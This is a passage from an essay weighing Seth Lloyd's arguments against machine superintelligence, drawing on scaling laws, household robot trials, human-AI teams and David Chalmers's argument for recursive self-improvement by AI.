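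DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion values and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. The probability the model typically gives to the correct next token then rises from about 14% to 16%. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the formula and got rather different constants, but with theirs too, a hundredfold increase in computation removes only a little more than half of the error above the floor.

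The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the returns from scaling are very poor. But a scaling law doesn't predict which abilities come with the lower loss. It predicts the average loss over all sorts of text, most of it easy. The few tokens that depend on following a proof or keeping track of an argument barely affect that average, yet they may be what matters to a user. A small drop in loss could therefore bring a large gain in some ability or no gain at all.

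*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to expect large gains. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model cannot repair them. In the experiments, models became more likely to make mistakes when their input included their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before each answer helped.

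The dispute in 2025 was largely about whether to keep scaling up the same kind of training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said on Patel's podcast in November that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase would by itself transform what models can do. Sutton had told Patel two months earlier that language models might prove to be another instance of the bitter lesson, because they rely on human writing and could lose to systems that learn from their own experience. Both were criticising a particular way of training models, and both still thought computation mattered.

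Developers had meanwhile found another way to use computing power. From late 2024 they trained models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI reported that its first such model, o1, did better on competition mathematics the longer it was allowed to think. Models of this type produced the gold-level Olympiad results of July 2025 that forecasters had thought so unlikely. Brooks would stress that people had to invent the method, and Sutton that it turned extra computation into ability. By 2026 companies were building data centres on the assumption that this would continue, which is only weak evidence that it will.

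Lloyd's distinction between raw and sophisticated processing still holds, but it no longer supports the conclusion he drew from it. Raw power turns into intelligence only through learning methods that people have to discover, and they have kept discovering them since 2012.

### Poggio's answer

Tomaso Poggio's "Not a chance" answered a different question, about emulation. Emulating a brain means copying its workings closely enough that the copy behaves as the original would, which is a much stricter requirement than performing the same tasks equally well.

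The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimates 10^18 operations a second for a network of simplified neurons, 10^22 if the electrical behaviour of each cell is included, and 10^43 for a simulation down to single molecules. Colossus 2's computing power falls between the first two estimates, so the main obstacle to the less detailed kinds of emulation is a lack of data. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. By Lloyd's count, a human brain has 20 million times as many synapses, and a wiring diagram does not show how strongly each one acts or how it changes with experience.

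Knowing which details to copy is hard too. Brooks described a study that applied the methods of neuroscience to the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, while it ran video games. By disabling transistors one at a time, the researchers found 98 whose loss stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other games. No engineer would conclude that these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*, and the finding did not explain how the chip works, even though people designed it and it has only about 4,000 transistors.

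Poggio was probably right, and he could stay right for a long time without this slowing AI down, since engineers did not need to understand their own brains before building deep learning systems. When Brooks gave his talk, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths replied that deep learning was in some ways a rebuke to human intuition, because a system that learns directly from raw data often finds a better way to represent a problem than its engineers would have.

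## Whether machines learn as slowly as people and can improve themselves

Lloyd's remaining arguments are about learning. He argues that deep learning reproduces only the pattern recognition part of human intelligence, and his evidence for this comes mostly from household chores. He also argues that machines learn as slowly as people do, and so will not improve themselves into something superhuman.

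### Tidying rooms and tying shoes

When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Lloyd writes, the most powerful room-cleaning robot was a Roomba, which vacuumed at random and squeaked when it got caught under the couch. In fact iRobot, the company Rodney Brooks co-founded, didn't start selling the Roomba until 2002. The correction strengthens Lloyd's point, since a computer could beat the best chess player alive at a time when nobody could buy even a Roomba. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988), observing that computers could match adults at intelligence tests fairly easily but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Deep Blue is weak evidence about deep learning, though, because it didn't use any. It searched through possible moves and scored positions by rules that people had tuned.

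Lloyd also wrote that robots could not tie their own shoes. Five years later, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) reported in *ALOHA Unleashed* that a pair of robot arms at Google DeepMind could tie a shoe on a table. Human operators demonstrated the task by moving two small arms by hand, while two larger arms copied them and cameras recorded the scene. A neural network learned from 5,133 of these demonstrations to choose the arms' movements one second at a time. It tied a bow in 70% of trials when the shoe started in the middle of the table with its laces spread out, and in 40% when the shoe lay at an angle and the laces were untidy. These figures are rough because there were only 20 trials per task. The researchers trained a separate network for each task, so the one that tied shoelaces could not hang up a shirt.

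Tidying is a harder test, because every room is different. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence sent wheeled robots into homes that were not in their training data and told them to clear up bedrooms and kitchens. *π0.5* (2025) scored the tests in three real homes by the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about half marks. The paper also reports that in mock-up homes, the robot put the requested object in the right place 83% of the time when it was a familiar kind of object and 94% when it was not. The higher score for unfamiliar objects is surprising, and may only mean that they were easier to grip. The company admitted that its robot often made mistakes.

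Figure, which makes humanoid robots, applied a stricter standard in September 2026. It tested its robot on tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels in 30 homes around San Francisco Bay. The robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, as Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. A Chinese news report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, explains that Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. The robot had learned the three chores elsewhere, but had never seen these homes or the toys, towels and bedding in them. It made beds successfully 67% of the time but cleared away the toys only 40% of the time, according to Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*.

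Each living room contained 13 to 15 toys. If a robot could fail on each toy independently, it would have to get each one right about 94% of the time to clear 40% of the rooms. A robot that got each toy right 83% of the time would clear only about 7% of the rooms. Figure's 40% may therefore be better than Physical Intelligence's 83%, although the robots and chores differed.

A few months before Figure's test, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, classed bedroom tidying and basic laundry as "validated in lab", one step short of pilot deployment, and cooking simple meals as early research. Household robots were two to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain thought speed mattered less than whether the robots could cope with new objects and surroundings. The San Francisco company Gatsby has sold apartment cleaning by humanoid robot for $150 a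 visit since May 2026, though Hart reports that autonomy is still a problem.

Lloyd's remark was fair in 2019, and household robots are still not reliable enough to tidy a room every day. But their movements come from deep learning, in which networks are trained on examples. Lloyd thought this technique was good mainly for recognising patterns, but networks of this general kind now also write proofs and computer programs. The robots' gains in reliability have come from more deep learning rather than from adding some other faculty.

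### Examples, hours and copies

"Education is as hard and slow for computers as it is for teenagers," Lloyd writes. This depends on what "slow" means. Machines need far more examples than teenagers do, but they can often process them in much less time, and a company can copy a trained machine instead of training another.

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but from far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), published before Lloyd's essay, reports that AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours. In Go it took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The full chess training lasted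 nine hours and 44 million games. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many, but AlphaZero had 5,000 specialised chips and played more than 1,300 games a second.

AlphaZero had no teacher either. It searched ahead to find better moves than its network would have picked alone. The network then learned to pick those moves, which improved the next search. The machine could improve itself this way within a board game because the rules determine immediately who has won.

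Language models also need far more examples than people. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much text as a child would encounter, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Chinchilla's training text was more than ten thousand times as long.

Lloyd's claim holds up better for robots, because physical events happen no faster for a robot than for a child. In Zhao and colleagues' project, 35 operators using ten robots took eight months to collect demonstrations of the five tasks, and training the networks then took about 265 hours. A smaller network trained on a quarter of the shirt data, about 2,200 demonstrations, never managed to hang up a crumpled shirt. With three quarters of the data, it succeeded 70% of the time, as often as with all of it. Figure now collects training data for its robots on a much larger scale,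 recording about 35 minutes of human activity every second, according to Fox, or nearly six years' worth a day. This broad training reduces the data needed to learn a particular chore, and the new model needed only half as much for one chore as its predecessor.

Every teenager has to learn algebra from the beginning, whereas a company can train a model once and run thousands of copies. Skills can also transfer to a different robot. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although nobody had collected folding data with those arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried to fold shirts by controlling the same arms.

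The same model could not finish loading a sweet potato into an air fryer by itself, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such lessons, the developers trained it on the instructions so that it would produce the steps without help. This is close to Lloyd's description of a pupil with a teacher, except that nobody has to repeat the lesson for the next robot.

### Human-computer teams

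Lloyd expects machines to complement people because the two notice different patterns. His example is chess, where he says the best players are people working with computers.

There was once good evidence for this. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, against opponents who included grandmasters with computers of their own. In a similar event in 2014, human-computer teams won 53 games and unaided programs won 42. But chess programs have since improved a great deal. Players in correspondence chess can consult them and take days over a move, and nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. People may still contribute something, because if perfect play leads to a draw, even a perfect player could not beat another. But recent results offer little support for Lloyd's claim.

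In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, from fields well beyond chess, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The teams did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams outperformed both when people were the stronger partner, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Teams looked more promising for creating something than for making a decision, but there were few creation tasks.

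Besides having different strengths, a team must apparently know whose judgement to trust in each case. The amateurs who won in 2005 were unusually good at this.

Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly before capable language models, but a later trial had a similar result. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone, using the researchers' instructions, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-4 alone partly because they lacked practice with it, which training could fix. But if the pattern holds, Lloyd's complementarity lasts in each task only until the machine becomes clearly better than its human partner.

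### Chalmers's argument and the replies

In October 2019 Lloyd had to defend his view that machines will not bootstrap themselves to superhuman ability. After his Edge talk, David Chalmers put the opposing argument to him, in roughly these steps:

1. Machines reach human level across a wide range of abilities, one of which is building AI.
2. Once they are slightly better than people overall, they are slightly better at building AI.
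3. They can therefore build better AI than people can, and so better AI than themselves.
4. The new machines do the same, and the process repeats until it reaches superintelligence.

The unstated reasoning behind the third step is that people built the slightly superhuman machine, so a better builder than people should be able to build a better one. Chalmers did not say how much better, and most of the disagreement is about that.

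Frank Wilczek replied that a growing quantity can level off. He mentioned P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer is no, as most experts believe, even a superintelligence would make slow progress on some problems. But this limit applies to people too, and a machine can far outperform them without solving such problems exactly. AlphaZero, for example, plays superb chess without having worked out the perfect game.

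Ability can also level off early or late. Suppose the first generation of machines improves on its builders by 50%, and each later generation's percentage gain is half the previous one. Ability then levels off at about 2.4 times that of the builders. If each gain is instead 90% of the previous one, it levels off at about 87 times. Wilczek would be right in both cases that growth stops, but in the second it would stop too late to be reassuring.

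Danny Hillis, a computer designer, objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine could be "incredibly smart" and still be unable to make a smart machine. AlphaZero's skill at Go, for example, would not help it design a neural network. Chalmers answered that abilities tend to rise together, and that even if only the ability to build AI grew rapidly, there would still be runaway growth in that ability. But machines that were good only at building more such machines might never do anything else people cared about, which weakens his answer. Companies, however, have an obvious reason to build research systems that can do other things as well.

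Lloyd replied that intelligence would not "go off to infinity", because computation is a physical process. Apart from exotic ideas such as computing with black holes, he expected machines to use electrons in ordinary materials at energies of about an electronvolt, where nature already operates. This is true, but Chalmers had not claimed that intelligence would become infinite. By the formula in Lloyd's 2000 paper, one electronvolt allows about 10^15 operations a second, hundreds of thousands of times the clock speed of a chip. That limit leaves room for a very large increase. Lloyd would need to show that the limit is close to human ability, and he does not do so with either his physics or his comparison with teenagers.

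He also conceded that deep neural networks were already starting to design the next generation of programming systems, and said this was not science fiction. Chalmers remembered a program from his childhood called "The Last One", which was supposed to write all future programs but did not quite succeed. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram said the main difficulty was specifying what a program should do.

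### Communal intelligence

Lloyd's alternative to the singularity was "communal intelligence". He argued that people are effective mainly because language lets them think and work together. He expected AI to join this shared intelligence gradually, as writing and printing had, and to help people as it did. The psychologist Alison Gopnik added that people already create intelligences superior to their own by raising and teaching children, and that nobody finds this alarming. Her comparison fits Lloyd's view, since children surpass their parents largely by inheriting what everyone else has learned. But new AI models arrive much faster than human generations, in months rather than decades.

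Lloyd then gave an example of runaway growth himself. For much of history, human population grew faster than exponentially. He explained this by adding a second term to the usual equation:

dN/dt = aN + bN²

Here N is the number of people, t is time, and a and b are constants. The first term represents ordinary reproduction, and the second represents the benefits of interaction, because the number of possible pairs of people grows with the square of the population. Under an equation like this, the population reaches infinity on a definite date, which Lloyd put at about 2070. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had made a similar calculation in *Science* in 1960 and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026. Lloyd noted with relief that growth had slowed long before then.

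The example shows that a loop can accelerate for centuries and then stop, but also that a community can produce explosive growth for a long time before it does. If intelligence comes from interaction, there is no obvious reason the interaction must be between people. Copies of an AI model can exchange messages as people do, and developers can put what one copy has learned directly into all the others. Communal intelligence is therefore a reason to doubt that a lone machine will bootstrap itself, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a large population of machines will.

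### AI doing AI research

AI already does some of the work of AI research. The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in late 2026, mainly because of an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

The work that AI doesn't take over limits how much it can speed up research. If AI did a quarter of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.33 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work in no time. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. The calculation leaves out projects that nobody would otherwise have had time for, so the true gain could be larger.

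Chalmers's argument requires machines that can find better ways of making AI, not just do a large share of the work. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of a decade's gains in software came from one idea, the transformer, which people invented. An AI system that did all the routine research work but never had an idea like that would help people build better AI but could not build it on its own.

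AlphaZero's self-improvement loop ran quickly because each game produced a clear result in moments. Testing an idea for training a model takes hours or days of computing, and the results can mislead. In this respect, research is more like tidying rooms than playing chess, so AI systems that do research faster than people may still spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Lloyd's claim that education is slow still applies here, but because the experiments are slow rather than the learner.

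For now, people are still part of the loop. They choose most of the questions and judge the answers, much as in Lloyd's communal intelligence. Chalmers's first step will be hard to dispute if AI systems start to produce inventions as important as the transformer. But if AI takes over more and more of the routine work for years while people still supply the ideas, Hillis will have been right that making smart machines is a separate dimension.
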